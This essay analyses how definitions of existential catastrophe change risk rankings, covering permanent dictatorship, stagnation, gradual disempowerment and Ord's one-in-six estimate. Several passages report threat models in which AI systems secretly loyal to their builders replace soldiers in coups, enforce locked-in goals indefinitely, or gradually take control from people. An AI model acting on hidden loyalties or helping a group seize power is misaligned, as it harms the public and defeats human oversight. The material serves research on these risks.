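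Caplan takes four dangers to a ruling group from George Orwell's novel *1984*: foreign conquest, popular revolt, a strong and discontented middle group, and the rulers' own loss of confidence. Conquest ended Nazi Germany. Revolt mattered less than one might expect. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Caplan attributes most of the change to succession. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping effectively privatised Chinese farming, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms grew beyond his control.

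New leaders softened partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by sealing its borders, as North Korea does, but it then loses access to foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals, so Caplan thinks it could survive stagnation. He also thinks stagnation would make it more stable, because a ruler who forbids all change does not have to work out which changes are dangerous.

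The usual danger to an individual dictator is defection by insiders. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik found that insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Another dictator often took over, so Svolik's figures are better evidence about rulers than about regimes. The record for totalitarian regimes is tiny, and Caplan says the linked collapses across the Soviet bloc basically count as one data point.

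### How technology could remove the limits

Caplan argues that better surveillance would help a regime less than Orwell's readers might think, because Stalin's successors kept the Soviet Union in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret sceptics inside the party were a greater threat to them. Brain scans or genetic tests might one day identify such people, and life-extending medicine might keep one leader in office indefinitely. Caplan accepts that technology can also weaken a regime, since photocopiers and fax machines helped dissidents to organise.

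AI could reduce a ruler's need for other people. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that coups have depended on soldiers and officials cooperating, and that AI systems could do their work without refusing orders. The systems might be openly loyal to a head of state, or secretly loyal to whoever built them. A small group might also keep the most capable systems for itself.

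| Limit on past regimes | How technology might weaken it | What could still end the regime |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Life extension, or an AI system that carries on the ruler's goals | The ruler has a change of mind |
| Defection | AI systems replace soldiers and officials | Faults or hidden loyalties in those systems |
| Revolt | Automated police, and an economy that strikes cannot stop | Sabotage, or help from insiders |
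| Foreign competition | One group gains a decisive lead in AI | Rivals catch up |

The last row was already in dispute in 2008. Bostrom's 2006 paper *What is a Singleton?* had suggested that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications would make it very hard to keep a monopoly for long enough. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, gives a reason to doubt his reply. The first developer to automate AI research might improve its systems so quickly that competitors never caught up. But the profile also describes ways power could stay spread out, for example if rapid improvement stalled or many companies had equally good models. Even a group that seized one government would be a long way from making every important decision in the world.

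Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel, Finnveden and Carl Shulman later made a fuller case in the 2022 report *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that an institution could store its goals as digital data, keep copies in many places and use error correction to repair damage. AI systems could then enforce the goals and check every new system against the original. They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

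This is a claim about what would be possible. It assumes that people can reliably give AI systems goals, that no outside power is strong enough to interfere, and that the founders want to fix their goals forever. Perfect copying would also preserve the founders' mistakes, so a flaw that nobody noticed at the start might bring the regime down much later.

### How long is permanent?

The difference between a very long dictatorship and a permanent one matters a great deal to a potential-based ranking. Suppose a world regime has a constant annual chance h of ending. Years under it are worth nothing, and later years are as good as they would have been anyway. If humanity would otherwise have had T good years, the expected share of the future lost is

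loss = (1 − e^(−hT)) ÷ (hT)

The table uses a future of one million years.

| Annual chance of ending | Average duration if nothing else intervened | Share of the future lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 years | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1 in 630,000 | 630,000 years | 50% |
| 1 in 4.7 million | 4.7 million years | 90% |

A thousand years of world tyranny would be among the worst things ever to happen, yet it falls far short of Greaves's suggested loss thresholds of 50% and 90%. To reach the 50% threshold, the regime would need an annual chance of ending below 1 in 630,000. The history of human institutions can't support such a figure, because none has lasted nearly long enough. The threshold is easier to reach if humanity's future would otherwise have been shorter. If it would have had only 10,000 good years, an annual chance of about 1 in 6,300 is low enough.

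The calculation also assumes that people recover fully once the regime falls. They might instead get another dictatorship, or inherit a ruined country.

### Secret lock-in

In practice, people would have to judge a new regime without knowing how likely it is to end. In "Secret lock-in", Greaves's example of the AI-backed dictatorship, only the inner circle knows that the regime is permanent. Suppose the public reasonably gives permanence a 30% chance and the inner circle gives it 99%. If a permanent regime destroys all of the future's value and a temporary one destroys none, the public would estimate that the takeover destroys 30% of expected value, and the inner circle would estimate 99%. Only the inner circle would call the takeover an existential catastrophe, whichever threshold is used.

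Greaves considers a definition that counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it actually destroys most of the future's value. Whether the takeover qualifies then depends on how long the regime lasts, and nobody can be certain while any chance of escape remains. If a definition instead relies on the evidence available to the person judging, people who never see proof of the lock-in could rationally expect rescue for the rest of history. A definition based on objective chances would give everyone the same answer, but the public could not find out what it was.

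For a forecaster, the probability has two factors:

P(permanent dictatorship) = P(world takeover) × P(permanent | takeover)

Past coups and conquests give some evidence about how likely a takeover is, but nobody has observed a permanent one, and nobody could confirm within a lifetime that a takeover was permanent. Forecasters can replace "permanent" with a fixed period to make the question answerable, but they may then count regimes that would take away only a small share of humanity's future. As Greaves notes, stopping a takeover with a high chance of being permanent would still reduce existential risk, even though nobody could prove that it would have lasted.

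### Estimates for dictatorship

Caplan estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| No fall in the number of independent countries | 0.1% |
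| Only one country left | 25% |

The number of countries makes by far the largest difference. If the last two rows were the only possibilities, the overall 5% would imply about a one in five chance that the world ends up as one country.

Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century. That is five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war and about a seventh of his estimate for engineered pandemics. The comparison overstates the risk of dictatorship, because Ord counts only permanent losses. If fewer than one in five of Caplan's thousand-year regimes were permanent, the figure would fall below Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Caplan also expected world government to emerge gradually over a few centuries, which suggests a lower risk this century. Rapid progress in AI is a reason to raise the estimate, since it might let a small group take over much sooner.

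Ord gives no separate figure for dictatorship. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he groups "dystopian scenarios" with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gives the whole group a 1 in 50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. His separate 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned artificial intelligence" may also cover AI that obeys a tyrant, in which case it already includes part of the risk of dictatorship.

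Under a potential-based definition, dictatorship could plausibly rank third among the named hazards, behind AI and engineered pandemics and ahead of nuclear war and climate change, but it could also rank below all of them. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but labels its profile "exploratory" and knows of only a few dozen people working to reduce the risk. Hadshar, announcing the profile in *New 80k problem profile*, describes it as one of the few write-ups of the overall risk.

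### Why progress might stop

In Bostrom's 2013 paper, "permanent stagnation" means that humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. The term covers unrecovered collapse and also a plateau, in which civilisation stays intact but stops advancing.

Economists have reason to take a plateau seriously because ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in 2020 that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and that research productivity across the US economy had halved about every 13 years. Countries have made up for this by employing more researchers, but they cannot keep doing so if their populations shrink.

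The economist Charles Jones showed in 2022 what could follow. In a simple version of his model, the growth rate of technology is

g = θL ÷ A^β

where L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and θ is a constant. If L shrinks at a steady annual rate η, technology approaches a ceiling:

final level ÷ present level = (1 + βg₀ ÷ η)^(1/β)

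Here g₀ is today's growth rate. Bloom and colleagues' results for the US economy suggest that β is about 3. If technology now improves by 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, the ceiling is 59% above the present level.

But a population cannot shrink forever. At 1% a year, eight billion people would become about 350,000 after 1,000 years. Either birth rates eventually recover and research can pick up again, or the plateau ends in extinction. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that stagnation has to persist everywhere, because one society that returned to rapid growth could end it. So falling population is a better argument for a long plateau than for a permanent one.

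AI weakens the argument further. If AI systems can do research, L depends on the supply of computing power rather than the birth rate. In the same model, 1% annual growth in the number of researchers would sustain 0.33% annual technological growth, while 30% annual growth in AI research labour would sustain 10%. Experiments, factories and clinical trials would still take time, so actual growth could be slower. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but they gave the same chance to automating every occupation by 2116. The questions are similar and the answers are 69 years apart, so neither date deserves much confidence. Still, anyone who expects either within this century should give less weight to a plateau caused by a shortage of researchers, and relatively more to one that a ruler imposes to stay in power.

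### A longer stay in a dangerous period

MacAskill worries about even temporary stagnation. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope, who will tire and fall if they stop halfway. Civilisation might likewise stop advancing after learning to make terrible weapons but before learning to defend itself against them.

Suppose the annual risk of an existential catastrophe during this period is 0.1%. If the period lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 10%. If stagnation stretches it to 500 years, the total is about 39%. But slower science would also produce fewer new weapons. If that cut the annual risk to 0.02%, the total over 500 years would again be about 10%. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on whether most of the danger comes from existing technologies or future ones. If most of it comes from future technologies, slower progress could give governments time to prepare.

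An extinction-only ranking gives no weight to stagnation at a comfortable standard of living as an outcome. It can still count a delay in technological progress as a risk factor for extinction if the delay raises the chance of a fatal pandemic.

### A billion years without major progress

Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's definition puts a sustainable, equal society that plateaus but lasts a billion years in the same category as extinction, even though such a plateau is not dangerous.

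If the billion-year society had eight billion people alive at any time, each living for 80 years, it would contain about 10¹⁷ lives. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation spread across space could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. On that scale, the billion-year society achieves almost none of what was possible. For someone who simply adds up well-being, even a one in a trillion chance of the larger future has an expected value of 10⁴⁶ lives, so losing that chance still means losing nearly all the expected value. But Cremer and Kemp also cite a low-range estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives if humanity stays on Earth. The billion-year society exceeds that estimate, so by this comparison it counts as no loss.

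Defenders of the definition can answer that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Nuclear extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent the 10¹⁷ good lives. That is a fair answer about the category, but someone who adds up well-being would still find the two outcomes almost equally bad, because on that view 10¹⁷ lives are negligible beside 10⁵⁸. People who doubt that simulated lives have the same value, or who care more about justice than about numbers, have good reason to leave this kind of plateau out of their ranking.

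If civilisation stays intact, permanent technological stagnation ranks last, alongside dictatorship, under the extinction-only definition and both collapse-based ones. For anyone who thinks stagnation likely, it might rank near the top under a potential-based definition that counts only a vast future in space as fulfilling humanity's potential.

### When preventing one catastrophe makes another more likely

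The obvious way to end stagnation is to speed up research, and AI is the most powerful tool for doing so. AI is also the largest risk on Ord's list. Governments could try to favour safer fields, such as vaccines over dangerous work on pathogens, but general-purpose AI would help with both. People who fear extinction most may therefore want to slow the AI development that people who fear stagnation want to speed up.

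Global control could prevent some catastrophes but could also enable dictatorship. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could build with simple equipment. He argues that surviving such an invention could require policing that can stop almost any individual and global governance that can stop any state. As one example, he describes a device that everyone must wear, with cameras and microphones that transmit to monitoring centres. Bostrom recognises that a despot could abuse these powers.

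Caplan recommends nearly the opposite: freedom for individuals to use new technology, close scrutiny of governments, and many independent countries. These measures would offer little protection if one person with the right equipment could kill millions. He concedes that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have usually overrated the need for drastic measures. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he warned that people who want world government to handle catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for something worse. Cremer and Kemp call this kind of danger "response risk", meaning that advice from people who study existential risk could do more harm than good.

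Totalitarian control might also fail to achieve its own aims. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But such states can be effective once their leaders take a problem seriously, as when the Soviet Union quickly developed nuclear weapons under Stalin.

Caplan's figures give a rough estimate of how much uniting the world would increase the risk of totalitarian dictatorship. Spread evenly over ten centuries, his 0.1% and 25% become about 0.01% and 2.8% per century. If every such dictatorship were permanent, a world government would have to reduce other existential risk by about 2.8 percentage points each century to offset the increase, roughly a sixth of Ord's estimate of total existential risk for the next hundred years. If only one dictatorship in ten were permanent,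 a reduction of about 0.3 points would be enough. Caplan did not estimate the risk if countries united deliberately and with strong safeguards, and Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. Someone who counts only extinction would ignore the added risk of dictatorship and support a world government if it reduced extinction risk even slightly.

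## Gradual erosion of values

A future could lose most of its value without a dictator, a war or an AI takeover. Suppose people hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems work better and cost less. Nobody forces them to, and incomes keep rising. A century later, people live comfortably but have almost no influence over companies or governments, and most of the world's energy and materials go to activities that no human wants or understands. Because people survive and civilisation still works, only a potential-based definition can count this outcome as a catastrophe, and only if the loss is large enough.

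### How competition could remove what people value

Bostrom set out an evolutionary version of this fear in his 2004 paper "The Future of Human Evolution". He suggests that the pleasures people take in music, humour, play and friendship have so far survived natural selection because they were useful, for example in attracting mates and allies, and that they may not stay useful.

Bostrom imagines two futures in which people can copy their minds into computers. In one, copies that work all the time earn more and multiply faster than copies that take time off, until almost nobody has any fun. In the other, people hand over one mental task after another to specialised programs. Eventually the economy contains highly intelligent organisations but no conscious beings, a world he later compared to a Disneyland with no children.

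Values can erode gradually without any group attacking another. Suppose 99% of an economy belongs to communities that spend part of their income on leisure, art and careful human oversight, and grow by 2% a year. The other 1% belongs to communities that reinvest that money and grow by 4%. The faster-growing communities would own half of the economy after about 237 years and 99% of it after about 473. If AI raised the two growth rates to 20% and 30%, the faster-growing communities would own half after about 57 years.

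In this example, 237 years of 2% growth make the slower-growing communities more than 100 times as rich. They can keep their own way of life, but they have lost most of their influence over everything else.

They could protect their position by taxing or restricting the faster communities, but only if nobody can opt out. Bostrom concludes that, under certain conditions, a globally coordinated policy would be the only remedy. This policy might require much of the same power that makes a permanent dictatorship possible.

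### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to present institutions. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because every known society has depended on people in this way.

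In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn by working. If AI systems do the work instead, wages shrink and companies earn less by meeting human needs. Companies that insist on close human oversight may lose business to companies that don't. People may also stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, which makes people more dependent on the machines once they arrive.

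Culture has also depended on people to pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a belief could become. AI systems that create and pass on ideas among themselves could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, the conversations became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

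States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Countries that rely on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and their governments tend to be less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens even less.

Using one institution to correct another may only move the problem. If the state shares out the profits from AI, people can still buy what they need, but they depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer relies on their taxes.

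Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today while their share of economic and political influence keeps falling. They compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools for making and sharing art than before but remain marginal within modern states. In the absolute case, people struggle to obtain food, land or energy because AI systems can outbid them. Only the relative case is purely an erosion of values, and they still call it an enormous loss of human potential.

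Each step towards either outcome can make sense to whoever takes it. A company cuts its costs, a lonely person finds a patient companion, and a government keeps up with a rival's army. Anyone who refuses such a step bears all the disadvantages of refusing, while everyone shares the loss of human influence that results from taking it.

### Gradual routes to collapse and extinction

A slow process can also end in an outcome that the narrower definitions count. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" route, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up and weaken society until a further shock causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this buildup to that of greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor by itself.

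Her example is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Any one of these might be manageable, but together they leave the world vulnerable to a shock it could once have absorbed. Both collapse-based definitions count the result. But a forecaster who assigns each catastrophe to its final trigger might blame a cyberattack on the power grid and miss AI's role over the previous 15 years.

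In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that AI far less capable than people could contribute in this way. For instance, governments competing over AI might become less willing to cooperate on other dangers, or might neglect safety. The paper describes possible causes but does not estimate how much risk each would add.

Gradual disempowerment might rank high even on an extinction-only definition. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long after losing influence, and he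 knows of no good solution. These are personal judgements, and they depend on whether AI systems would leave people enough resources to live on, which is disputed.

### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both gradual accounts leave out much of what societies do when a new technology threatens them. In his view, both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that might slow or reverse the process. He expects strikes, political movements and possibly violence. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, farm workers later broke threshing machines, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI.

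Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread the same way everywhere. The European Union may cushion workers better than the United States, and the Chinese government may control deployment more tightly. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the technology arrives.

His criticism gives good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth, uncontested decline. But he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers. Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while people still have influence, although the danger is less obvious then. Kulveit and colleagues add that national restrictions could backfire if the countries that gave people the least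 influence became the most powerful. Conflict over AI might also prevent value erosion but make war more likely, which would move some of the risk into the extinction and collapse rankings.

### A large loss below the threshold

Whether value erosion appears in a potential-based ranking depends heavily on the loss threshold α, the share of the future's value that must be lost before an event counts. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an erosion that destroys 40% of the future's value, and a 5% chance of extinction, which destroys all of it. The expected loss from erosion is 20%, four times the 5% from extinction, but a threshold above 40% would exclude erosion from the ranking.

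| | Erosion | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 5% |
| Value lost if it happens | 40% | 100% |
| Expected loss | 20% | 5% |
| Counted risk with α at 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Counted risk with α at 30% | 50% | 5% |

With the threshold α at 50%, the erosion does not count, although its expected damage is four times as large. Lowering α to 30% puts it at the top of the ranking by a factor of ten. Convergence Analysis calls losses below the threshold "non-existential trajectory changes" and warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

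The average loss can also hide a chance of catastrophe. If the erosion is equally likely to destroy 80% of the future's value or none of it, the average loss is still 40%. But a forecaster who sets α at 50% and counts final outcomes would now find a 25% chance of catastrophe, five times the chance of extinction.

As with stagnation, the loss counts for less under Greaves's formula if people already expect it. Suppose the future is worth 100 without erosion and 60 with it. Leaving extinction aside, an even chance of each gives a present expected value of 80. If the erosion then happens, expected value falls to 60, a loss of 25%, which is too small to count even with α at 30%.

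Dividing the process into steps causes a further problem. If each of 45 steps removes 5% of the remaining expected value, about 90% is lost by the end, but no single step comes close to Greaves's suggested thresholds of 50% and 90%. The definition can count the loss only if someone treats the whole process as one event. Ranking risks by expected loss would avoid the threshold and the division into steps, but it would rely even more on estimates of how much value each outcome contains.

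### Is change the same as loss?

People who defended slavery saw its abolition as the loss of a valued way of life. Most people now see abolition as moral progress, so a future generation might be right to abandon values that seem essential today. Trying to preserve present values forever could cause a different kind of catastrophe.

The best reply concerns why values change. People may give up a value because argument or experience convinces them it was mistaken, or the groups that hold it may lose out to groups that don't. Much past progress involved both. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive to their citizens partly because they relied on them for work, taxes and military service. If he is right, some moral progress depended on states needing their citizens, and AI could remove that need. Past progress would then be weaker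 evidence that future changes will be improvements, though this would not show that they will be bad.

### Whose values are the baseline?

No list of values has everyone's agreement, which is close to Cremer and Kemp's complaint about potential-based definitions in general. Kulveit and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking how far institutions satisfy what people want, whatever that may be. For example, a religious farmer and a secular artist can both object to losing all influence over their society, even if they disagree about what it should value.

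This works less well for culture, because culture shapes what people want. A generation raised by AI companions might be satisfied with the lives those companions encouraged. Analysts can instead rank the risks separately under several moral views and see where the rankings agree. A future in which nobody can feel anything would probably be unacceptable under most views. The views are much more likely to differ on a future in which people are happy but powerless, so analysts who give a single figure for that risk need to state the values behind it.

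### Can anyone forecast it?

In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. A slow erosion of values may involve no such event. Christiano made a similar point about AI in 2019, writing that there might never be a moment when people agreed that things had gone wrong.

Forecasters could still estimate the chance that some condition will hold by a given date, such as wages making up less than a fifth of world output in 2070, without needing an event to forecast. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. Such measures would reveal a loss of human influence, but a forecaster would still need to judge whether the loss was reversible and how much value was lost with it. Ord's estimate for climate change already works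 this way, with a point of no return as the condition.

### "Better Futures"

Humanity might also miss most of the value it could achieve without losing any that it has now. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, make this argument in "Better Futures", a series of essays from the research organisation Forethought. They divide the expected value of the future into two parts:

expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

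Surviving is the probability that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if it does. Suppose Surviving is 90% and Flourishing is 20% of the best feasible value, which gives an expected value of 18%. Removing every remaining threat to survival would raise this to 20%, but so would increasing Flourishing from 20% to just over 22%.

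The forum version of *No easy eutopia* uses gambles to compare futures. "Eutopia", a near-best future, is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting the other future for certain. The series argues that many futures fall far short of eutopia even if they are rich, advanced and full of things people care about.

The case rests partly on treating value as the product of many factors. A future that scores 80% on each of ten factors achieves only about 11% of the best possible value, and one that scores 100% on nine and 10% on the last achieves 10%. One factor is population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and how good their lives must be. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* argues that a society could lose almost all potential value by getting this one question wrong. The post also acknowledges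 "easygoing" moral views, on which many different futures come close to the best, so the argument will not persuade everyone.

Even if only a narrow range of futures is good, we might be likely to reach one if enough people recognise what is good and work towards it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few arrangements of metal can fly. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to share the right values, but they think a minority could achieve much by bargaining with everyone else. However, bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats, and those threats could destroy the gains.

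*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical forum post, objects that MacAskill's model multiplies factors between zero and one and so can never give a negative result, although a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. The post also argues that, with hundreds of factors, the model could give the average future so little value that work on improving it would be astronomically more important than work on survival. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) claims only that the two kinds of work are comparably important, because he thinks that improving the future is probably harder to make progress on.

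Another difficulty is that a future with only a tiny fraction of the best possible value may still contain a great deal of value. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren, since today's world without any harm or pain might score just as low.

The shortfall that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe would not appear in most rankings of catastrophic risk. On Greaves's definition, a future that delivers 20% of the best feasible value involves no loss if people already expect only 20%. Bostrom's wording suggests measuring against the best feasible future, which would make the same outcome an 80% loss.

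## What the one-in-six estimate becomes under each definition

Ord's one-in-six estimate uses the potential-based definition. Converting it into a chance of extinction requires knowing how much of each hazard's risk comes from extinction. Ord doesn't give that share for any hazard, so any conversion depends on assumed shares.

### Ord's table

Aird (2020) lists all of Ord's figures in a public database of existential-risk estimates. Each figure is his personal estimate of the chance that a hazard destroys humanity's long-term potential between 2020 and 2120.

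| Hazard | Odds | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
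| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000001% |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All anthropogenic risks | 1 in 6 | 17% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

The probabilities for the separate hazards add up to 19%. If the hazards were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 17.8%, and rounding could account for the remaining difference from one in six. The top four rows of the table make up 98% of the sum, so the total would still be about one in six without nuclear war, climate change or any of the natural hazards.

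Ord adds that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of 3.3% to 30% for AI alone. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird finds this range surprisingly narrow for such an uncertain subject. A commenter replied that the range may simply reflect rounding, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be off by a factor of about three.

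In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said he did not expect the book's short accounts of each risk to compel readers to accept his numbers. He published the numbers because words such as "serious" could mean one in a million to one reader and one in ten to another.

### What the four largest rows may contain

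Ord gets his 10% figure for AI risk by multiplying two estimates. He gives a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future in the transition. The second estimate includes outcomes in which people lose control but survive.

It is also unclear which AI failures the 10% includes. Aird separates five:

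- AI systems that don't try to do what their operators want
- systems that try but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that obey a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that follow the values people think they hold, when their real values are different
- systems that cause harm without pursuing goals, for example by destabilising nuclear strategy

Ord writes mostly about the first, but he also mentions a slow slide into an AI-controlled future and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. If he left some of these out of the 10% but doesn't consider them negligible, his total for AI should be higher than 10%. Including them would probably lower the share of AI risk that comes from extinction, since a tyrant with obedient AI would usually want people to rule over.

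The 2% for "other" risks covers dystopian scenarios and four other kinds of hazard. That averages 0.4% for each of the five, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war, so he must think at least one of them is a much larger risk than nuclear war. If most of the 2% comes from dystopias, very little of it is extinction risk. The "unforeseen" row can't be divided because nobody knows which hazards belong in it.

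### How one in six became a chance of extinction

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), an article from The Conversation, correctly reports Ord's estimate as a one in six chance of "existential catastrophe". But its headline refers to extinction, and it describes his table as a list of potential extinction events. Its author, a data scientist, doubts that the numbers are accurate and suggests reading them as a ranking of outcomes by likelihood. The confusion still matters under that reading, because a ranking of existential risks may differ from a ranking of extinction risks.

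The Australian politician Andrew Leigh has made the same substitution more than once. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he gave Ord's figure as the chance of a "species-ending event" in the next century. In 2026, as an assistant minister, he gave a lecture that the University of Tasmania advertised as "The Economics of Human Extinction". AAP's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* quotes him defining extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no second act" and then citing Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe".

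Even people who know the subject well use "extinction" as shorthand for existential catastrophe. On the podcast, Wiblin described the table as Ord's best estimates of the chance of each hazard "causing a human extinction". Ord replied with his wider definition, which includes an irrevocable collapse.

Ord counts a catastrophe at the point of no return, which widens the gap between his estimate and forecasts of extinction. If people passed such a point in 2110 and the last of them died in 2300, the event would count toward his total for 2120 but not toward a forecast of extinction by 2120.

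### An illustrative extinction total

To see how much the substitution could matter, suppose that half of the risk from engineered pandemics, unforeseen hazards and other anthropogenic hazards is extinction. Let s be the share of AI risk that is extinction. Leaving out the small rows,

extinction total = (10% × s) + 50% × (3.33% + 3.33% + 2%)

The second part comes to 4.33%. The table varies s from 20% to 90%.

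| Share of AI risk that is extinction | Extinction from AI | Extinction from the other three rows | Total | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 1 in 16 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1 in 15 |
| 50% | 5% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 1 in 11 |
| 90% | 9% | 4.3% | 13.3% | 1 in 7.5 |

These figures are not Ord's estimates. On these assumptions, someone who quotes one in six as the chance of extinction overstates it by a factor of 1.25 to 2.6. Counting all the risk in the small rows as extinction would add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

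The assumption that half the risk in the other three rows is extinction risk matters as much as the share for AI. With s fixed at 50%, the total is 5.9% if a tenth of that risk is extinction risk and 12.8% if nine-tenths is. For engineered pandemics, the share could plausibly be high on Ord's view if he has in mind pathogens designed to kill everyone, or low if he expects isolated communities to survive a collapse.

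On Ord's definition, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but this ranking is less secure than it looks in his table. If extinction accounts for 20% of the AI risk and half of the pandemic risk, the extinction risks are 2% from AI and 1.7% from engineered pandemics. If the pandemic share is above 60% and the AI share stays at 20%, engineered pandemics rank first, even with Ord's own estimates unchanged. These figures use the species version of extinction, and the successor version could lower AI's 2% further.

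### What a collapse-based total would need

Under the narrow collapse-based definition, the total would lie between the extinction total and one in six, since Ord already counts unrecovered collapse. To calculate it, a forecaster would need to divide the probability in each row among extinction, unrecovered collapse and survival in an intact but ruined civilisation.

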